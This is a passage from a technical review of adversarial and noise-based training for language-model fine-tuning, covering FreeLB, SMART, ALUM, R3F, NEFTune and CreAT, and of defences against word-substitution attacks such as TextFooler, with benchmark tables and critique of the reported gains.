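3. Add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation by $\alpha$ along its own normalised gradient and project it back into the radius.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ passes.
6. Update the parameters once, using the total.

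FreeLB stands for "free large-batch", because averaging over $K$ perturbed copies resembles training on a batch $K$ times as large. The published algorithm never uses the perturbation from the last ascent step, so with $K = 3$ the model trains on three versions of each text: one with random noise, one after a single gradient step and one after two. This takes three forward and backward passes, compared with four for three-step PGD. An earlier method, "free" adversarial training, updated the parameters after every ascent step, so the model had already changed by the time each new perturbation was used.

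Dropout causes a similar mismatch. It switches off a different random set of units in every pass, so each step of the search would use the gradient of a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the same dropout mask, which sets the units that are off, throughout the search.

They tested mainly on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. The overall test score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base, and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. The latter result used an ensemble of seven models for each task, so it says little about how much a single RoBERTa model gains. For single models, they trained with five random seeds and report medians on the development sets, here with standard deviations in brackets:

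| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB, changing masks | FreeLB, one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.61 (1.67) | 87.14 (1.29) | 88.13 (1.21) |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 67.57 (1.30) | 69.31 (1.16) | 71.12 (0.90) |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.69 (0.54) | 90.93 (0.66) | 91.42 (0.72) |

With five runs per method, the gain is about five times its standard error on CoLA, 2.7 times on RTE and 1.8 times on MRPC. These figures are rough because they treat medians as means, but there is little doubt about the gain on CoLA and some doubt about the gain on MRPC. Keeping the mask fixed accounts for half of the gain on CoLA and 40% on RTE, so it matters about as much as the search itself.

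Gains were smaller on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Test accuracy rose from 84.13% to 84.81% on the easy questions and from 64.44% to 65.36% on the hard ones. Zhu and his co-authors do not report how much these results varied between random seeds. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, their development accuracy rose from 77.56% to 78.81%, but test accuracy was only 72.2%, against 72.1% reported for plain RoBERTa. Most gains in this period were measured only on development sets, and the smaller difference on the test set is a reason for caution about them.

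### What FreeLB's robustness measure covers

Zhu and his co-authors describe the FreeLB models as more robust as well as more accurate. They measured the largest increase in loss that any perturbation within a given radius causes,

$$\Delta L_{\max}(X, \varepsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(X + \delta) - L(X),$$

and estimated it with a PGD search of 2,000 steps. In a preliminary check, searches from 100 random starting points converged to almost the same value, so the estimate is probably close to the true maximum. The median increases, counting only texts that every model classified correctly, were:

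| Task | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.00051 | 0.00047 | 0.00030 |
| CoLA | 0.00061 | 0.01282 | 0.00014 |
| MRPC | 0.0102 | 0.0057 | 0.0036 |

FreeLB had the smallest increase in loss on all three tasks. Zhu and his co-authors link this to its better accuracy, but their figures support the link only on RTE. On CoLA, the PGD-trained model was more accurate than the ordinary one (70.84 against 69.91), even though its loss increased 21 times as much. On MRPC, the ordinary model was the most accurate of the three and also the most sensitive to perturbations.

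The measure also uses no altered text. Zhu and his co-authors argue that an attacker who can perturb embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only change words, because embeddings can be changed in ways that words cannot. This holds only if the radius is large enough to include the embeddings of the replacement words. Showing that FreeLB defends against word substitutions requires testing it on actual substitutions, as later studies did.

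### SMART

In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) blamed poor fine-tuning on huge models overfitting small datasets and on large updates destroying what the models learned in pretraining. They added a separate loss term to address each problem.

The first term is virtual adversarial training with two changes. It measures the perturbation by the max norm, and it uses a symmetric divergence between the output $p$ on the clean text and the output $q$ on the perturbed one:

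$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] + \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p].$$

For tasks that predict a number, the squared difference between the two outputs replaces the divergence. The second term, called Bregman proximal point optimisation, involves no adversary. It uses the same divergence to compare the current model's outputs on clean texts with those of a slowly updated average of its earlier versions, so the parameters can move freely as long as the outputs do not change too quickly.

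The method allows several ascent steps, but Jiang and colleagues used one. They started from random noise and scaled the gradient so that its largest coordinate was 1. Their step size of $10^{-3}$ was a hundred times the radius $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, so every coordinate with more than a few per cent of the largest gradient overshot the limit, and the projection clipped it to $\pm\varepsilon$. This is nearly the fast gradient sign method from 2014, with a random start and a target that needs no label.

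The gains were larger than FreeLB's on most tasks. RoBERTa-large reached 92.0% on RTE's development set, compared with 88.1% for FreeLB and 86.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. SMART was ahead of FreeLB on six of eight tasks and behind on CoLA and on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same. Removing each term in turn from BERT-base shows where the gains came from:

| Fine-tuning | MNLI | RTE | MRPC |
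|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 63.5 | 89.0 |
| Both terms | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.3 |
| Adversarial term only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.2 |
| Update limit only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 90.8 |

On MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs to classify as entailment, contradiction or neither, the adversarial term alone produced 0.9 of the 1.1-point gain. On RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, either term alone produced nearly all of the 7.7-point gain. This larger gain therefore does not require perturbed embeddings, since limiting the updates works almost as well. Both terms penalise changes in the model's output, which may be what matters on a small dataset.

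Jiang and his co-authors tested robustness on ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people wrote over three rounds to fool existing models. SMART raised RoBERTa's development accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%, where the baseline came from the paper that introduced the dataset. Because ANLI uses real sentences, this comes closer to testing a defence than a measurement in embedding space does. But the sentences predate SMART, and nobody searched for weaknesses specific to the model trained with it.

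### Adversarial pretraining

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, extended the perturbation from fine-tuning to pretraining with a method called ALUM. In pretraining, BERT learns to predict words hidden from a text. The original word is the label, but other words often fit just as well. An ordinary adversarial loss would train the model to predict the original word under every perturbation, so ALUM uses the virtual loss, which penalizes only changes in the prediction. Like SMART, it takes one gradient step from a random start. The virtual loss has ten times the weight of the ordinary loss during pretraining and equal weight during fine-tuning.

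Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps and used the adversarial loss only in the second half. As a control, they trained another BERT for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about the same time. They describe an adversarial step as "approximately 1.5 times longer" than an ordinary one, but the total times match only if it took about 2.2 times as long.

All the models then had ordinary fine-tuning. The last column of the table gives the share of the control's shortfall from a perfect score of 100 that ALUM removed:

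| Test | BERT | BERT, equal time | ALUM | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 | 12% |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent, F1 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 10% |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddOneSent, F1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 12% |
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 5% |
| ANLI test, accuracy | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 4% |

SQuAD consists of questions about passages, and its adversarial version adds distracting sentences to those passages. The training-time control makes these results unusually good evidence that the adversarial loss helps. The gains in points are much larger on the adversarial tests than on the ordinary ones, and Liu and his co-authors conclude that the method improves both generalisation and robustness. However, ALUM removed about the same share of the shortfall on ordinary and adversarial tests of the same kind, as we would expect from a model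 that is simply better at the task. The larger gains in points therefore do not establish a separate gain in robustness.

RoBERTa had already trained on about 160 gigabytes of text, and another 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining raised its MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%. With ALUM it reached 90.9%, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. ALUM also raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on ANLI's development set from 53.7% to 57.7%, with all of the improvement in the second and third rounds. Adding SMART during fine-tuning gave another small gain on ANLI and several other datasets, so adversarial training in pretraining and in fine-tuning are at least partly complementary.

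Larger models brought back the scaling problem that Miyato and his co-authors had met in 2016. *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a transformer with a modified attention mechanism, reports that the variance of the embeddings grows in models with billions of parameters and makes adversarial training unstable. Scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT), which the paper proposes, therefore normalises the word embeddings before perturbing them. The DeBERTa team report that normalisation helps substantially, especially in larger models, but they applied SiFT only to a version with 1.5 billion parameters, on the SuperGLUE benchmark, and left a fuller study for later.

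### Is the gradient direction needed?

Random noise needs no gradient, so it takes less computation than an adversarial perturbation and is a useful alternative if it works as well. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) removed the gradient step from SMART and kept the rest of the penalty. Their method, R3F, penalises the symmetric divergence between the outputs on $x$ and on $x + z$, where $z$ is random noise from a normal or uniform distribution. A variant, R4F, also limits how much the final classification layer can amplify changes in its input.

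If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, an ordinary update takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, R3F takes 4, and SMART with one gradient step takes 6. This saving made it practical to try R3F on summarisation, where it raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, from 24.19 to 30.31 on a set of Reddit posts.

Aghajanyan and colleagues conclude that noise matches or exceeds FreeLB and SMART. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* took this as settled two years later: that paper (2022) used R3F as a baseline and left out the other two because R3F had outperformed them. But the main comparison set R3F's best result from ten runs against FreeLB's published figures, which were medians of five. Comparing medians with medians for RoBERTa-large gives a different picture:

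| Task | FreeLB | R3F |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MRPC | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| CoLA | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.8 | 96.2 |

FreeLB is slightly ahead on three of the four tasks, but the differences are small enough that different training settings could explain them. On SST-2, ordinary fine-tuning with longer training and a corrected optimiser had a median of 96.9, higher than either method. R3F's best run on RTE reached 88.5%, well below the 92.0% published for SMART. The results show that a method that needs less computation can come close to FreeLB, but not that it is better.

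It is also unclear whether the noise caused R3F's gains. Each coordinate of the noise has a scale of only $10^{-5}$. In a two-class task, this typically changes the log-odds by $10^{-5}$ times the length of their gradient. Even if that length were 100, the change would be only 0.001. A small change $\Delta$ in the log-odds produces a symmetric divergence of at most about $\Delta^2/4$, so the penalty would be at most about 0.00000025, too small to influence training noticeably. If the clean and noisy passes use different dropout masks, the masks would change the output far more than the noise does. R3F would then mainly train the model to give the same answer whichever units dropout switches off.

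This objection applies less to SMART, although its radius is also $10^{-5}$, because in many dimensions a gradient step is much stronger than random noise. With 100,000 coordinates, the gradient step can produce about 100,000 times as much divergence as the noise.

Aghajanyan and his co-authors attribute the benefit to reducing "representational collapse", in which fine-tuning discards general information from pretraining. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentiment, froze it and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. One of their two variants did best on every task, ahead of SMART. This supports the idea that penalising changes in the output preserves useful information, but it does not show what has to cause those changes.

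### Noise in chatbots

Noise had its most striking success in the fine-tuning of chatbots. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, fine-tuned generative language models on pairs of instructions and answers, adding uniform noise to the embeddings. For a text of $L$ word pieces with $d$ numbers each, the noise is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u, \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-1, 1).$$

NEFTune takes its scaling rule from FreeLB and related work. With $K = 1$, FreeLB as published draws exactly the same noise as NEFTune, trains on it once and never uses the gradient step that would make the noise adversarial.

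The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Meta's LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters won 29.79% of the comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, and 64.69% after fine-tuning with noise. Noise raised the win rate by 7.5 to 9.3 points on three stronger datasets. Scores on four standard multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness did not change.

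Noise also made the answers longer, and Jain and colleagues found that length correlated strongly with AlpacaEval scores. They argue that length alone cannot explain the gains and that noise mainly reduces overfitting. The noise-trained model had a higher loss on its own training data. Two other results support their account: its loss on a different instruction dataset was slightly lower, and it copied less wording from the training answers. Still, scores on the standard tests did not change and the judge tends to rate long answers higher, so the 35-point jump probably overstates the improvement in quality.

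Experiments that test noise and adversarial perturbations under the same conditions are more useful for judging whether the gradient matters. In both 2016 and 2018, noise improved results on the IMDB reviews by less than half as much as adversarial perturbations did. Those models were LSTMs, and a pretrained transformer could behave differently. Running FreeLB with $K = 1$ and $K = 3$ on the same tasks, with the same mask rule and tuning effort, would separate the effect of the gradient from that of the noise.

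### Perturbations that reach the encoder

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* that the gradient helps only on some tasks, depending on which part of the model it disturbs. They divide a model into a pretrained transformer encoder, which turns each word into a vector reflecting its context, and a small classifier on top, which is trained from scratch during fine-tuning. An attack can raise the loss either by changing the encoder's output a lot or by making a small change to which the classifier is sensitive.

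In one study, researchers fine-tuned BERT on four tasks and measured the loss on perturbed inputs and the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs with and without the perturbation. Adversarial perturbations always raised the loss more than random ones. On sentiment and MNLI, they also changed the encoder's output much more than random ones did, and adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.2 and 0.9 points, respectively. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, adversarial perturbations changed the encoder's output no more than random ones did, and adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.4 points.

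Four tasks can show only a loose association, so Wu and colleagues also intervened. Their method, CreAT, searches for a perturbation that both raises the loss and makes the encoder's output $h$ less similar to the original:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(x + \delta) - \tau \cos\big(h(x),\, h(x + \delta)\big).$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the weight of the second aim, and $\tau = 0$ gives ordinary PGD training. The scores for BERT-base, averaged over five runs, were:

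| Fine-tuning | MNLI | Names (WNUT) | Dialogue (DREAM) | HellaSwag | AlphaNLI | Exam reading (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 48.6 | 63.0 | 39.4 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| FreeLB | 85.5 | 48.2 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 48.8 | 64.5 | 39.2 | 65.1 | 63.3 |
| PGD | 85.2 | 49.7 | 63.8 | 36.0 | 64.9 | 63.0 |
| CreAT | 85.3 | 49.9 | 66.0 | 40.5 | 67.0 | 68.0 |

All four methods improved MNLI scores by about a point. On the five harder tasks, CreAT raised the average by 2.0 points, while SMART lowered it slightly and PGD lowered it by 0.8. Wu and his co-authors report a gain of 0.1 for FreeLB, but its five scores in the table average 56.0, 0.3 below ordinary fine-tuning. Earlier studies had mostly reported tasks like MNLI, where adversarial training works, so this table usefully corrects the impression that it helps everywhere.

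The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older methods. Wu and his co-authors fixed the radius at 0.1 for all of them, ten thousand times what SMART's designers had used. FreeLB's score on HellaSwag rose from 36.6 to 39.8 when the step size was reduced from 0.1 to 0.001, so PGD's low score on that task may partly reflect poor settings. But none of the older methods beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than half a point on HellaSwag, while CreAT gained on all five harder tasks.

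They also used CreAT to continue BERT's pretraining, and trained a control for the same number of ordinary steps. They tested the models on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of GLUE examples that people and programs had altered to mislead models, for instance by replacing words. Average accuracy was 35.4% for the original BERT, 36.4% for the control and 39.1% with CreAT. Fine-tuning the original BERT with FreeLB gave 37.6%.

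## 2019–2026: tests against altered words

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* that the studies of FreeLB and ALUM did not address attacks that search for replacement words to fool a particular model. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give an example from IMDB in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. An ordinary model classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but replacing "found" with "discovered" changed the classification to positive.

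### What an attack may do

TextFooler, the most common attack in these studies, deletes each word of a text in turn and records how far the model's probability for the correct class falls. It then goes through the words, starting with those whose deletion lowered the probability most, tries a list of near-synonyms for each and keeps the one that lowers the probability most. The attack stops when the model's answer changes or no words are left to try. The attacker needs the model's probabilities, but not its parameters or gradients.

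The strength of such an attack depends on how many candidates it may try per word, how similar the altered text must be to the original, what share of the words it may change and how often it may query the model. Earlier studies had set these limits so differently that nobody could compare the defences. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) therefore fixed all four limits in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They allowed 50 candidates per word and required a similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and altered texts, measured by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.

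The tests used two datasets. AGNEWS contains news articles, on average 44 words long, labeled with one of four topics. The attack could change up to 30% of the words, or about 13 in a typical article. On the much longer IMDB reviews, it could change up to 10%, or about 20 words. The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words, or 2,200 for an average news article.

### Eleven defences under the same attacks

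Li and his co-authors trained BERT with ten existing defences and one of their own, FreeLB++, which is FreeLB with more steps and no limit on the perturbation's length. PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT and *InfoBERT* (2020) also perturb embeddings, and *InfoBERT* adds two regularisers. ADA and MixADA train on texts that a known attack has altered in advance. DNE and ASCC keep each perturbed word within the region that its synonyms span. SAFER and RanMASK average the model's outputs over many randomly altered copies of a text, using 100 copies on AGNEWS and 16 on IMDB.

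Accuracy on clean texts and under two of the three attacks was, in per cent:

| Training | AGNEWS, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| ADA | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
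| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

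The third attack, TextBugger, produced results similar to TextFooler's. Accuracy on AGNEWS was 23.5% with ordinary training, 32.9% with FreeLB and 55.9% with FreeLB++. On IMDB it was 5.3%, 22.9% and 42.9%.

Training on perturbed embeddings therefore gives some real protection against changed words. Under the TextFooler attack, a model trained with FreeLB correctly classified about 125 more of the 1,000 AGNEWS test texts than a model trained without it, and 191 more of the 1,000 IMDB texts. Accuracy on unaltered texts rose by less than a point, too little to explain these gains. Li and colleagues call the improvement from such methods "very insignificant", which seems too harsh, although the attack still fooled the FreeLB model on two thirds of the texts it had classified correctly.

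FreeLB++ did much better under TextFooler, but the attack still succeeded on about half the texts. On AGNEWS under BERT-Attack, which uses a BERT model to find replacements that fit the context, FreeLB++ scored below FreeLB and five other defences. With 1,000 texts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so FreeLB++'s 2.1-point deficit to FreeLB and its 1.4-point lead over SAFER on IMDB may both be due to chance.

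Li and his co-authors had the defences use a different synonym list from the attacks, because a real defender can't choose the attacker's words. The two lists still overlapped considerably. When the defences used the attacker's list instead, accuracy under TextFooler on AGNEWS rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. FreeLB and FreeLB++ need no list, a practical advantage that comparisons with a shared list would not show.

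The result also depends on what the attacker can observe. If SAFER's altered copies vote on the answer instead of averaging their scores, its accuracy under TextFooler jumps to 78.6%. Changing one word often leaves the vote unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which replacements bring the attack closer to success. Li and his co-authors consider this an unfair comparison, since no effective attack on voting models existed.

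### Larger perturbations or a better search?

FreeLB++ took 30 steps on AGNEWS and 10 on IMDB. Each step of length $\alpha$ can lengthen the perturbation by at most $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \|\delta_0\| + t\alpha.$$

The step size $\alpha$ stayed fixed in these experiments, so taking more steps also allowed larger perturbations. With $\alpha = 0.03$, for example, three steps can add a length of 0.09 and thirty steps 0.9. FreeLB++ may work better because its search corrects its direction more often, or because its perturbations are larger, which one long step can also achieve. The benchmark can't separate these explanations. Repeating the experiments with $\alpha$ reduced as the number of steps $t$ grows, so that $t\alpha$ stays the same, could separate them.

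A smaller experiment on AGNEWS does suggest that size matters. Li and his co-authors varied the radius for PGD and FreeLB:

| Radius | PGD, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| No limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

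Raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler. At a radius of 1, PGD and FreeLB performed almost equally, so FreeLB's averaging over several perturbations added little once the perturbations were large enough. No matching experiment tested a better search at a fixed perturbation size, though later work on single-step training for text is relevant to that question.

A larger radius did not help FreeLB against BERT-Attack. One possible reason is that some of BERT-Attack's texts no longer mean the same as the originals. Yoo and Qi warn that language models propose words that are likely in the context, whether or not they preserve the meaning. A model that changes its answer to fit the new meaning is still scored as wrong.

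The best defence took more steps than the best clean accuracy. Without the norm limit, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both methods, while accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB. Designers had tuned earlier versions for clean accuracy, which helps explain why those versions defended weakly. On AGNEWS, FreeLB++ went past the best number of steps for clean accuracy and still had 95.1% clean accuracy, more than ordinary training.

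### Does the radius reach the next word?

Zhu and colleagues claim that their embedding adversary is "strictly stronger" than one that changes text, but this holds only if the radius is large enough to include the replacement words. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) object that replacing words often moves a text outside the radius, to points the model never saw in training.

Distances between embeddings make it possible to check both arguments. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, give an average distance of 1.48 between words in the standard pretrained BERT model. Replacing $n$ words, each with one at distance $d$, changes the text by a total length of

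$$\sqrt{d^2 + \dots + d^2} = d\sqrt{n}.$$

Thirteen average replacements, the most that Li and his co-authors allowed in a typical news article, therefore have a combined length of $1.48\sqrt{13}$, or about 5.3. FreeLB's radius limits the change to the whole text. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses radii between 0.15 and 0.6, following FreeLB's original settings. One average replacement is about 2.5 times as long as the largest of these radii, and thirteen are about nine times as long.

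Synonyms should be closer together than average words, but thirteen of them would fit within a radius of 0.6 only if each were within about 0.17 of the word it replaces, a ninth of the average distance between words. Formento and his co-authors are therefore very probably right that such attacks fall outside the radius, and the claim that the embedding adversary is strictly stronger does not hold at these settings.

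It doesn't follow that the training is useless against them. To first order, replacements of total length $\ell$ at an angle $\phi$ to the gradient do more damage than the worst perturbation within the radius only if

$$\ell\cos\phi > \varepsilon.$$

For $\ell = 5.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.6$, this requires a cosine above 0.11. A news article of 44 words has about 34,000 coordinates in BERT, so a random direction would typically have a cosine of 0.005. An attack selects its replacements carefully, so its cosine will be higher than that, but none of these studies measured how much higher. The linear approximation is also doubtful over such a long distance.

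The radius experiment on AGNEWS gives more direct evidence. A limit of 1 gave the same results as no limit, so the perturbations apparently never grew longer than 1. That is shorter than the average replacement, yet accuracy under TextFooler was more than twice as high with PGD as with ordinary training. Protection evidently extends some way beyond the perturbations used in training.

Conversely, *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) points out that a model can be weak against perturbed embeddings and still withstand word substitutions, because the vectors that fool it may not correspond to any real word. Training against those vectors uses some of the model's capacity on inputs that an attacker restricted to text can't submit.

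A larger radius makes this problem worse. Formento and his co-authors ran about 30 steps on a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods and mapped each perturbed embedding to the nearest word. "Already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". Each step had a length of 5, more than three times the average distance between words in BERT, so this is an extreme case. But the training target remains "sports" however far the words drift. Formento and his co-authors found that too many steps made the defence worse, and Li and his co-authors also saw accuracy fall when they increased the number of steps beyond the best value.

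### FreeLB++ on short sentences

Formento and colleagues also tested FreeLB++ on MR, the short snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, where it helped much less. Compared with ordinary training, FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 13.8% to 16.4% but lowered it under TextBugger from 5.8% to 3.8%. RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose more, from 12.0% to 20.0%.

Their own method, SemRoDe, starts by running an attack on 10% of the training texts. It then adds a loss term that trains the model to reduce the difference between its final layers' representations of the original and altered texts, compared as groups. With BERT, its accuracy under TextFooler was between 38.2% and 40.0%, depending on which attack supplied the altered texts. The version trained on BERT-Attack's texts did best, so the protection did not depend on having seen TextFooler.

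Defences often look worse when the designers of a rival method run them, and SemRoDe may have tuned FreeLB++ less carefully than its own method. The short sentences may also matter, because two or three words often carry the whole opinion in a 20-word snippet, so an attack needs few changes. But SemRoDe's success on the same snippets shows that they can be protected well.

SemRoDe also needed less computation. It took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, including the time to create altered texts, whereas FreeLB++ took nearly 13 times as long.

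### Training on altered text

The most obvious defence against changed words is to train on texts with changed words, but finding changes that fool the model is slow. TextFooler needed 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, and training would have to repeat such attacks as the model changes.

Yoo and Qi reduced this to 5,988 seconds with a method called A2T. It ranks words by the size of their gradients instead of deleting each one in turn. A2T also uses a smaller model to check that the meaning stays similar. Before each adversarial pass through the data, it creates altered texts equal to 20% of the training set and gives their loss the same weight as the ordinary loss. Altering more of the data did not reliably make the model more robust.

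For BERT, the attacks succeeded on these percentages of texts:

| Dataset | A2T's own attack, ordinary training | After A2T | TextFooler, ordinary training | After A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9 | 12.7 | 85.0 | 66.0 |
| MR | 20.9 | 13.2 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 25.4 | 11.5 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 53.3 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 92.2 |

A2T protected models strongly against its own attack, but much of that protection was lost under TextFooler, even though both attacks take their synonyms from the same kind of word list. Across four attacks from the literature, four datasets and two models, A2T lowered the attack success rate in 30 of 32 comparisons, often by only a few points. It also raised clean accuracy on IMDB from 93.97% to 94.49%, so real altered text can act as a regulariser too. On MR, it gave almost no protection against TextFooler, which supports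 the idea that short snippets are hard to defend.

Meng and colleagues created new altered texts for every batch. Their attack uses a linear approximation to choose real words. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that represents the whole text, and picks the word whose embedding has the largest gradient. It then tries replacements for that word and keeps the one that moves the text's vector farthest along the gradient, which to first order should raise the loss most. The attack can process many texts in parallel, so it is fast enough for training.

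On AGNEWS, this training cut TextFooler's success rate from 87.6% to 25.1% and left clean accuracy practically unchanged. Accuracy under attack was therefore about 71%, compared with 51.5% for FreeLB++, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies limited their attacks differently. On IMDB, TextFooler's success rate fell from 99.0% to 75.3%, which leaves an accuracy under attack of about 23%. FreeLB++ looks better there by the same rough comparison.

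### A guarantee for a fixed list of synonyms

Jia and colleagues allowed word substitutions that give the median IMDB review $10^{31}$ variants, too many for any attack to try. They trained models with interval bound propagation, which covers every variant at once.

For each word, the method finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and all its permitted substitutes. Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, and the box extends from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first and from −0.1 to 0.3 in the second. A unit that computes twice the first coordinate minus the second then has an output between $2(0.2) - 0.3 = 0.1$ and $2(0.5) + 0.1 = 1.1$. The method computes such intervals through every layer to obtain an upper bound on the loss. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this bound.

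On IMDB, the best model trained this way had 75.0% accuracy against a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined texts. The same network had 7.9% accuracy under attack after ordinary training and 35.2% after training on randomly altered texts. The bound guaranteed the correct answer for 74.2% of the texts under every permitted combination of substitutes. Jia and his co-authors did not test adversarial training, because running an attack at each step would have been too slow.

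The guarantee covers only a fixed list of at most eight substitutes per word, so it does not apply if the attacker uses a word outside the list, or inserts or deletes a word. The method also lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The boxes include many points that match no real word, and the intervals widen from layer to layer, so the bounds can become too loose to be useful in a deep network. Yang and colleagues left the method out of their tests on BERT for this reason. With an LSTM on five-star Yelp ratings, they found that it reduced clean accuracy from 64.8% to 42.6% and increased the time for each pass through the data from 6 minutes to 610.

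During training, their own method moves the embeddings of synonyms closer together and those of unrelated words apart, so that replacing a word with a synonym becomes a small perturbation. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS, another substitution attack, from 16.6% to 81.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.3%. It added less than 10% to BERT's training time. However, the defender used the same definition of synonyms as the attacker, and the experiments with shared lists on AGNEWS show how much that can help the defense.

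Treating all synonyms as one word would not work. When Jia and his co-authors linked every word to its neighbours, and their neighbours in turn, 19,122 words ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Fixed test sets and a larger model

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) reports that SMART and FreeLB are especially helpful in making RoBERTa more robust, although even the strongest models it tested remained vulnerable. *InfoBERT* also reports that FreeLB improves robustness by a large margin. Adversarial GLUE's examples came from attacks on other BERT and RoBERTa models, so, like ANLI's, they do not target the defended model.

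In 2026, Abouzaid and his co-authors used FreeLB as a baseline for a much larger model, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters. They attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and misspellings, on tasks that test factual claims (FEVER), multi-step questions (HotpotQA), common sense (CSQA) and social situations (SIQA). Accuracy was, in per cent:

| Dataset | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, attacked |
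|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8 | 24.5 | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| HotpotQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 43.8 |
| CSQA | 68.1 | 48.0 | 74.1 | 22.1 |
| SIQA | 52.6 | 40.6 | 82.1 | 65.0 |

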